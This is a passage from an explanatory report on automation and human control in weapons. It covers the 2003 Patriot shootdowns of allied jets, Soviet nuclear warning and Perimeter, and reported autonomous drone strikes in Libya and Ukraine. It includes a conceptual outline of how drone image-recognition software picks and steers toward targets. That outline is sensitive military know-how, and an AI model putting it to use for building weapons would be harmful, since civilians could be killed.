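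This delegation is easier to defend at sea, where few innocent objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. SIPRI notes that the land version of Phalanx engages only airborne projectiles, while the ship's gun can also fire at fast boats, apparently because the risk to bystanders is higher on land. Watts told the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that the Ministry of Defence had classed Phalanx as merely "automated" in doctrine it has since withdrawn.

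### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based air-defence missile, works over a much wider area, where friendly aircraft and airliners also fly. The clearest public account of how crews run it is John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system on and off since the late 1970s. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is close to all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence what the computer does next.

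The computer classifies an object by comparing its flight profile with stored criteria for aircraft and several kinds of missile. It also uses "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A reply can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply doesn't prove that it is hostile, because an airliner or an allied jet with a broken transponder may not answer.

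According to Hawley, Patriot's engineers took the logic for its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted great risks. Patriot operates in far more crowded airspace. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance to units was not to use automatic mode.

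Ballistic missiles changed this. MIT OpenCourseWare's class slides on Patriot (2004) give a total flight time of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four for the shorter-range Al Samoud. The crew has only part of that time, and Hawley thinks the calculations are too complex for a person to do step by step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and Hawley thinks this made the Army overconfident. His 1992 paper warned against relying on the mode but had little effect.

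### The British Tornado, 22 March 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first aircraft was a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, which had British and American witness statements, the flight recorder and the wreckage.

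As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot's stored criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than on the ones Iraq was known to have. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

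The Patriot crew's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had also not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes that could have identified the jet. The Tornado's transponder had a fault in the other mode, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

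US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that its officials attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". The British list of contributory factors is longer and more useful because it includes the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the routes planned for returning aircraft. Any of these could have caused another accident even after technicians fixed the transponder.

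A person fired this missile, so the Tornado case does not show a machine killing without approval. However, the machine supplied almost everything that person knew when approving the shot.

### The American F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a safeguard. Units could leave Patriot in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nobody could launch a missile until someone had taken what Hawley calls a "second look". Eleven days after the first shootdown, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

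There are two accounts of how this happened. One is Central Command's summary, relayed in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to the summary, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also took the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the unit the battery was defending. Each report made the operators who received it more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. The summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

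According to Hawley, the ballistic missile on the screens was a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. When the interceptor neared the expected intercept point, its seeker searched for a missile and found the F/A-18.

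The accounts differ over whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's account explains more, and he worked on the Army's later study of the accidents, but he published it 14 years after them. If he is right, the switch that commanders had added to give people a second look triggered the firing.

The two sources also differ over discipline. Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director, which he thought unfair, but a Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts could be true if the command rejected the board's advice.

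### What the Army changed

According to Hawley, the Air Force immediately barred Patriot units from engaging, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Crews launched no more Patriots in that campaign. There is often too little time to ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile, and Hawley thinks the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

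The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists longer-term changes, including satellite radio links between battalions and higher headquarters, and software that better identifies and classifies objects in the air. The British inquiry led to 12 recommendations. The commander who reviewed it added others, including a check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

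Training changed less. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills operators needed to track everything else in the air. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not made the courses much longer. He added that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when operators faced unscripted situations.

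### Supervision at machine speed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 allied flights during the campaign and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, but those were two of only 11 engagements in total, by Hawley's count. An operator who knew only that Patriot was about to fire would therefore have had to allow for a chance of nearly one in five that the target was friendly. Training crews to trust the software made sense for a mass missile attack, but not when so many allied planes were flying.

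The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it intercepted at least eight of the nine Iraqi missiles. It also concluded that the operating procedure was largely automatic and poorly suited to the conditions, and asked for more oversight and control by operators. Such oversight is hard to achieve because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and recognising, within a minute, when it is wrong. An Army general, Michael Vane, described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

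Human control does not by itself prevent mistaken attacks. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. SIPRI recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and using a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and already expecting an attack, believed it was a fighter diving at them. They would probably have held their fire if they had trusted the computer more.

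Both kinds of failure are reasons for better information and training, but neither shows that one mode is always safer. Hawley supports a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm a crew trying to approve every shot. He objects to counting a person at the console as control when that person lacks the skill or time to intervene. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. That is a better reason to doubt the distinction between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" than the machine's speed alone. The accidents are consistent with automation bias, but an accident report cannot separate it from fear, orders or bad training.

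### Harpy

Unlike Phalanx and Patriot, which respond to incoming threats, Harpy searches for its target. It is an Israeli loitering munition from around 1990, built to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, operators program a route and an area in which it may attack. The drone circles over that area until its seeker detects a radar signal that matches its programmed targets, then dives on the transmitter and explodes. If the first-choice type of radar doesn't appear, later models can switch to a second. SIPRI classes the original Harpy as operating in complete autonomy after launch, so no human is in or on the loop.

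This makes Harpy the clearest older example of software choosing a target during an offensive attack. The operator knows the area and the kind of radar, but not which radar will be switched on. *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability*, a study of human control over such drones, notes that Harpy is often described as an autonomous weapon, unlike many later loitering munitions, where a person authorises the strike and can stop it.

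In 2017, SIPRI identified only four operational loitering munitions that could find and attack targets on their own, all Israeli: Harpy, its successors Harop and Harpy NG, and the Orbiter 1K. The last three also had a mode with a human in the loop, and operators seemed to reserve the autonomous mode for attacks on radars. Azerbaijan reportedly used the human-controlled mode when it struck six Armenian targets with Harops in April 2016. Britain, Germany and the United States had begun developing similar weapons but cancelled them, partly for cost and technical reasons and partly because autonomous targeting was controversial. The US Air Force reportedly did not want a weapon it could not control at all times.

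Military radars suit this method because they emit signals that few civilian devices resemble. The drone can therefore find a radar without recognising its shape or judging behaviour, but it cannot detect an ambulance parked beside the antenna.

### Fixed rules and learned recognition

Phalanx and Harpy both follow fixed rules. Engineers chose the conditions and can write them down, such as whether an object is approaching, on course to hit, and within a set range of speeds. A learned recogniser, such as the image software on the drone that searches for trucks, is trained by adjusting millions of numbers until it labels example pictures correctly. Nobody writes a rule for "truck" or can fully work one out from the numbers afterwards.

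Some weapons fall between the two. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can search an area for armoured vehicles by comparing radar images with a stored signature, and it reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings. In 2017, SIPRI counted it as the only guided missile in service that selected its own targets. The missile deals with more cluttered surroundings than Phalanx, but people still specified what it looks for.

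Fixed rules do not prevent accidents. The Tornado matched Patriot's criteria exactly because they were too broad. But the investigators could read the criteria, see the problem and ask for narrower ones. If a learned recogniser made a similar mistake, they would have to test it on many more images to find the cause, and retraining might fix one error and introduce another. Phalanx's record is therefore weaker evidence of how well a drone would distinguish an army truck from a farmer's than its supporters sometimes claim. Lessons about crews transfer better, because a person watching a screen has the same few seconds to decide whatever software the weapon uses.

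### Nuclear warning and the false alarm of 1983

Nuclear forces automated their warning systems but, as far as outsiders can tell, left the order to launch with people. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles several minutes later. Computers turn these signals into an alert. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less, so leaders who want to respond before it lands might have only minutes to decide.

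These systems have produced serious false alarms. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air-defence command showed a large Soviet attack after data from a training exercise got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm, in which the number of missiles displayed kept changing.

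The best-known case occurred in the Soviet Union in the early hours of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He explained in later interviews that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

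How close this came to war remains disputed. Petrov had no authority to launch, and his report would have passed through several people before anyone gave an order. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that neither country would ever have considered using nuclear weapons on data from a single system. The Russian government has an interest in that account, though it is also the more plausible one for a normal day. But 1983 was a tense year, and senior officers would have had little time to question a subordinate's report confirming the attack. Almost everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own account.

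### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. Western writers often call it "Dead Hand". Most public knowledge of it comes from retired Soviet officers, especially Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on it and later described it to the American analyst Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman.

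In their account, the leadership would activate Perimeter in a crisis. The system would then use light, radiation and seismic sensors to watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and would check whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

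In this version, leaders had to switch the system on. Software would then assess whether the country's leaders had been lost and, if it determined that they had, transfer the power to launch to the officers in the bunker, who would decide whether to fire. No other well-documented system has come so close to delegating command in nuclear war to software, even though a person would have given the final order.

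Sources disagree about whether the bunker crew was always part of the design. Some former Soviet officials, interviewed by American researchers in the early 1990s, described a version that sensors could have triggered without a crew. Hoffman concluded that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. The more detailed testimony supports him, but it comes from a few men remembering secret work, and no one has published the design. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was still in service, but he did not make clear what role people now had in it.

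Yarynich argued that Perimeter was stabilising because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he is killed can wait out a doubtful warning. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the sensors and links failing only in a real attack, which is hard to test.

### Promises of human control

Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint commitment that year at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement China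 had made jointly with the United States.

The American review covers the actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself, while the statement made with China in Lima covers only the decision. Either country could therefore comply with the statement while software produced most of the information its leader saw. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, joined neither that statement nor the three-country commitment.

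All these commitments are political declarations without inspections or penalties. Neither the United States nor China is known to have withdrawn the 2024 statement, and Biden's departure from office did not formally end it. The Trump–Xi understanding of 2026 would also cover nuclear use if Bessent's broadest account of it is accurate.

### AI in warning and intelligence

A program could influence a nuclear decision without any authority to launch. It might label a sensor reading as a missile, interpret satellite pictures as showing an enemy preparing its submarines, or rank a strike first among the options. The leader would still decide, but would rely on information the software had put together, as the Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado did. There is pressure to use such tools. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve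 his command's decision-making but must never make the decisions. The evidence from simulated nuclear crises concerns language models in games, not any warning system in service.

Defenders of the present arrangements reply that warning relies on more than one sensor and more than one person. Satellites detect heat and radars detect objects, so an error in one should not appear in the other. Officers compare the two before anyone alerts a president. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 support this, because in both cases people looked for confirmation from a different source and found none.

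The protection works only while the sources fail independently. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm in one crisis out of a thousand. If the errors are unrelated, both sensors will be wrong in one crisis out of a million. If the same program interprets both feeds, a single flaw could make them agree, and the chance of a joint error could rise to nearly one in a thousand. Central Command's account of the F/A-18 describes something similar, in which two batteries and a command centre each took the others' error as confirmation. A reasonable safeguard would be to keep one warning channel that AI has not processed and to show officers the raw readings. The American promise about "informing" a decision could require this, but its public wording does not include that requirement.

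Outsiders can check very little of this. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot report and kept the full version classified, even though Patriot is a conventional weapon and its victims included allies. No nuclear state lets foreign inspectors examine its warning software, and a government could prove it had kept AI out of launch decisions only by revealing how it makes them.

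## Drone strikes in which software reportedly chose the target

Harpy finds its targets by their radar signals. Trucks, guns and soldiers don't emit such distinctive signals, so a drone needs a camera and image-recognition software to find them. Russia and Ukraine have both put such software on cheap attack drones, largely because of jamming.

### Why jamming pushes drones toward autonomy

Much of the fighting in Ukraine depends on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer while watching live video from the drone's camera. The commands and video travel by radio, and a jammer drowns them out with noise on the same frequencies.

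Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the signal from a jammer near the target grows stronger relative to the pilot's as the drone approaches. If the drone is ten kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer of the same power, the jammer is 20 times closer and its signal is about 400 times as strong when it reaches the drone. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control in the last few seconds.

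One remedy for jamming is a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot stays in control to the end, but it limits the drone's range and can snag. Another remedy is terminal guidance, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. Both armies now use terminal guidance routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

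Jamming disrupts satellite navigation too. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that recognises landmarks such as crossroads to correct its position. It can then fly home or keep flying until the satellite signal returns.

All this explains navigation and terminal guidance better than it explains target selection. A pilot who sees a truck before the link fails can mark it as the target. If the link fails before anyone has found a target, or the drone flies beyond the link's range, the crew can either give the drone coordinates or let it search for a target. Coordinates are enough for a fuel depot but not for a moving truck.

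Another motive for using drones that need no pilot is to protect drone pilots, who have become prime targets, according to the New York Times correspondent Kramer (2026) in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister for six months in 2026, expected Russia to find a way to counter Ukraine's current medium-range drones. In dev.ua's *Fedorov*, he called cheap drones that search for and destroy targets "the next step".

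### From the camera to the impact

The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drone, needs little equipment for terminal guidance. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use it and that its onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes the drone, told NPR that its software uses simple image-recognition tools.

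A typical system of this kind works in four steps, which it repeats many times a second:

1. The camera takes a picture.
2. A recognition model looks for objects from a fixed list of classes, such as "military truck" or "person". It draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a score between 0 and 1.
3. A rule picks one box. It might discard scores below 0.7 and classes that aren't on the mission's list, then take the highest score that remains.
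4. The steering software turns the drone so that the chosen box stays where it should be in the picture, and the drone flies into the object.

The score measures how closely an object resembles the training examples, not whether it is hostile. If two trucks score 0.91 and 0.88, the drone attacks the one with 0.91, even if it scored higher only because of how light fell on its side.

Targets are harder to recognise from a distance. Suppose a drone's camera produces a picture 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees. At 500 metres the picture covers a strip about 577 metres wide, so a truck seven metres long fills only about eight pixels. At 100 metres the truck fills about 39, but a drone flying at 25 metres a second is then four seconds from impact. A better camera helps, but the picture is still clearest just before impact, when there is little time to use it. In tests run by Ukraine's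 defence ministry in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls, according to Hindustan Times.

### Following a marked target and searching for one

A drone that follows a marked truck and a drone that searches for any truck can share almost all their software. In simplified form, the difference is one line:

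```
target = the box the pilot marked
target = the highest-scoring box in an allowed class
```

A drone can track and steer towards a target in the same way whether a person or software chose it. Azhnyuk told NPR much the same about his own technology, which can navigate, choose a target or fly towards one without a person. A developer could therefore use a software update to let a drone with terminal guidance select targets, and the drone would look the same.

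The change has a large effect on errors, because software that follows a mark has to track only one patch of the picture, while software that searches has to judge everything the drone flies over. In an invented example, a road has one army truck and 200 other objects on or beside it. The software recognises the truck nine times out of ten and mistakes each other object for an army truck one time in a hundred. On average, it produces 0.9 correct detections and two false ones, so more than two-thirds of its detections are wrong. Where real targets are rare, even a low error rate per object can produce mostly false detections. A crew can reduce this problem by sending the drone to a small area where they already expect to find the enemy.

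### Libya, March 2020

The first widely reported claim that a drone had attacked people after its software chose the target came from the United Nations' independent Panel of Experts on Libya. In March 2021 the panel described fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, when forces of the UN-backed government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* recounts that the panel's account attracted little notice until Zak Kallenborn and David Hambling wrote about it.

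*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints the key passage. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 (a small Turkish quadcopter) and other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", an ability it called "fire, forget and find".

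The "or" leaves it unclear which weapon hit which target, and "remotely engaged" describes a piloted drone at least as well as an autonomous one. The panel's sentence on programming describes how the weapons had been set up, not a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 found and dived at a soldier without a data link. The passage refers to an annex on the drone but cites no flight log or recovered software that would show which mode it used.

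The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that an autonomous attack had killed anyone. In a report carried by the public radio station WRVO (2021), Jack McDonald of King's College London noted that the panel had not made clear whether the Kargu-2 was flying autonomously or manually. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether it had caused any casualties.

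STM, the drone's maker, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). STM had a commercial interest in the answer, so its denial is not conclusive either. People sent drones against a retreating force, but it is not known what the software decided.

### The Ukrainian test of 2024

The claim about Ukraine is much more specific, but it has a single source. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) attributed it to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker and senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

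Kokhanovskyy said Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* adds that they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets. Kokhanovskyy said there was no connection to the drones, not even video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

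If that is right, people chose the area, the time and the mode, and the software chose every object the drones attacked. "Everything" probably means every object in the classes the model had learned. Even that is alarming if one of the classes was "person", because an image recogniser of this kind would have trouble telling a wounded or surrendering soldier from one still fighting.

There was no video, so nobody watched the attacks. According to Tom's Hardware, the Ukrainians later sent piloted drones to look at the area and concluded that the losses included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Later accounts put the number of soldiers at two or several. This is weak evidence of who or what killed them, because the area was heavily contested and other weapons could have left the same bodies and wreck. Pictures taken just before the attack would help, but none of the accounts mentions any.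 The accounts also don't explain what happened to the rest of the ten drones, which may have missed, crashed or hit the same targets.

Kokhanovskyy's part in the test is uncertain. dev.ua identifies him as a co-owner of Aero Center and attributes the test to the Ukrainian military, while AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* describes the drones as his. Both may be right, if his company supplied the drones and soldiers flew them. He may have watched the operation himself, or he may have heard about it from the unit, which would make his account second-hand. According to Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, he was a professional computer game player and then a games entrepreneur before he moved into drones.

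He also has a stake in the subject. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to change its rules on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which still require a person for the last step. The article says he "confirmed" the killings, but he is the source of the claim. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and none of the many later articles cites a second witness.

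Still, he volunteered a story that embarrasses his own government, and he did not claim that the weapon had become a success. He says the test was not repeated and that the restrictions stopped further work. One academic whom New Scientist consulted concluded instead that the attack must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better. A single test is consistent with either explanation, and also with a disappointing result that nobody wants to advertise.

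### What Ukraine permits and what it has tested

Accounts differ on what Ukraine's policy prohibits. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the researcher Gerald Mako writes that Ukraine officially fields no systems that can select and engage targets without a person, and prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people. dev.ua, citing defence-industry sources, also limits the ban to enemy personnel.

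Taken literally, the broad version can't be correct, because it would forbid the terminal guidance that Ukrainian units use every day. In September 2026 the defence ministry announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, Hindustan Times reported. The ministry added that a human makes the decision to use the technology. This is a weaker assurance than saying that a human chooses each target, because an officer who switches on a search mode has also decided to use the technology.

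The narrower version fits better with what Fedorov has disclosed. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reported his statement that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot, using it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. Ukraine had not mass-produced it. Fedorov said the drones aimed at fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians (Antena 3, *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*). A ban that protects only people would allow such strikes, although an attack on a depot or a truck can easily kill people nearby.

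A government could also test these drones while maintaining that it does not "field" them. The Pentagon's directive similarly lets prototypes be tested before officials approve them for use. The limits of Ukraine's ban in 2024 are also unclear. Kokhanovskyy's test may have broken the ban, been an exception to it or taken place before it existed.

Fedorov is a better witness than Kokhanovskyy because he was in a position to know about the programme as minister, and because he acknowledged something that Ukraine's official position plays down. But he had been dismissed before he spoke, had long promoted autonomous weapons, and named this drone among the technologies he might work on in the private sector. His assurance about civilians is also hard to check, since the drones had no link to a pilot who could have seen what they hit.

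Ukraine may soon relax its rules. According to Tom's Hardware, officials at the embassy event indicated that the government was discussing this with defence companies. In *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026), Fedorov's aides said the technology was focused mostly on recognising military equipment, not soldiers. But the ministry was also giving allied companies access to more than five million annotated battlefield videos to train their models, and some show how people run or hide as a drone closes in.

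### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia mass-produces, flew towards the station in a group of about six. It hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukraine's state news agency first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

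Kramer published the first detailed account seven weeks later. He relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team that had examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They told him that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that near the station its software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks.

The investigators had several pieces of evidence, none of which is conclusive alone:

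| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas and no radio signals | Nobody steered the drone in flight | An autopilot following a preset route |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The drone processed pictures on board | Navigation by camera, or terminal guidance |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone found its way by landmarks | The pictures concern the route, not the target |
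| Code naming types of target | The software could recognise propane tanks | The module may have come from another drone |
| Flight in a group, with attacks in waves | The attack resembled earlier Russian tests | Ordinary drones also attack in groups |

The Jetson Orin is a small computer for robotics and image processing that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the parts were genuine. It said it does not sell them in Russia but that resellers offer them widely. Nvidia's confirmation makes the identification reliable, but it does not show what the computer was doing.

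Antena 3, whose article follows the New York Times report, acknowledges that a missing antenna would not prove that a drone chose its own target, since it might have followed a preset route, but argues that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. However, the terrain pictures suggest that the drone navigated by camera, and comparing live pictures with stored ones is a good reason to carry a powerful chip. Of this evidence, only the target list suggests that the drone could also find its own target.

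The code is therefore the most important evidence. Ukrainian officials said that the module was not encrypted and that they could see which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. They could probably read the class names and the ordinary program around the model, but this would not show how the model would respond to a particular scene.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which drone the code came from. The New York Times reporters saw two unexploded drones, both from earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Meduza's own summary attributes the unencrypted module to the drone that struck the city, but that drone exploded. The case is strong if investigators recovered a working module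 from it, but less certain if they read the code on an intact drone from another attack and inferred, plausibly, that the July drone carried the same software.

No Russian official appears to have publicly confirmed or denied this account of the drone. Neither Meduza nor The Insider, two Russian news outlets that covered the findings, quotes a reply from Moscow. Everyone who examined the code was on the Ukrainian side, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising both Russian attacks on civilians and Western chips in Russian weapons. The findings could still be true, and Nvidia's confirmation supports one of them, but outside experts have yet to publish an examination of the software.

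### Whether the drone was "fully autonomous"

The news site Semafor ran the headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). If the Ukrainian findings are right, nobody could stop the drone after launch, so no human was in or on the loop. But people had already made the most important decision, which was to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, where civilians were likely to be nearby whichever object it hit.

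How much the software chose depends on how it searched. Many guided missiles pick a point to hit on a ship or building that a person has selected. If the drone could attack only a propane tank at that one station, its software similarly chose a point on a target that people had already selected. If it could attack any propane tank it found in the neighbourhood, it selected a target under the American definition.

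Published accounts differ on whether operators chose the target. Kramer writes that they directed the drone to a particular petrol station. Hindustan Times writes that they sent it to an area without designating a target and left it to look for something in a category it had learned. A file showing the boundaries of the search would be better evidence on this question than a description of the drone as "autonomous".

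The software also did not choose the people who died. According to The Insider, the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station. The deaths came from this failure of steering or navigation, and the target selection may have worked as intended. A piloted drone could also have hit the wall, though a pilot who saw people sheltering there might have tried to turn away.

Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS analyst who helped write *Defining Autonomy*, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians, a judgement Rzeczpospolita presents as conditional on the findings. She called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, which is a broader claim than saying that AI chose the target on 6 July. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* reports her view that such technology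 is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the weapon more modestly as a preprogrammed tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

"Reportedly chose its own target within an area chosen by its operators" is an accurate description of the drone, though a poor headline.

### V2U and other drones with the same chip

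Russia had tried similar software on another fixed-wing drone, the V2U, before using it on the Molniya. Ukrainian military intelligence found that the V2U also carries a Jetson Orin and navigates by comparing live camera pictures with stored photographs of the ground. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* lists its other parts, including an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller, and Chinese motors and batteries. A country under sanctions can evidently build such a drone from ordinary commercial components.

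The intelligence agency says the V2U can select targets by itself, and CSIS's Bondar and Mande call it fully autonomous. But Russia has not always used it that way. According to Antena 3, Ukrainian air-defence experts told the New York Times that tests of self-targeting on the V2U began a few months before the Molniya tests started in May 2026, and that some of the V2U tests involved only last-mile targeting. A wrecked V2U is therefore not by itself evidence of an autonomous attack.

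Finding a Jetson Orin chip in a weapon does not prove that software chose the target. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported on a Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, that carried the chip and a radio modem that let Russian operators control the drone by hand from up to 150 kilometres away. According to Tom's Hardware, a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, has claimed that another version, the MS001, identifies targets on its own. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence also found the chip in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M, The Insider reported. The chip in each of these weapons might recognise targets, read the terrain or do both, so a count of recovered chips would greatly overstate the number of autonomous strikes.

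### What wreckage and testimony can prove

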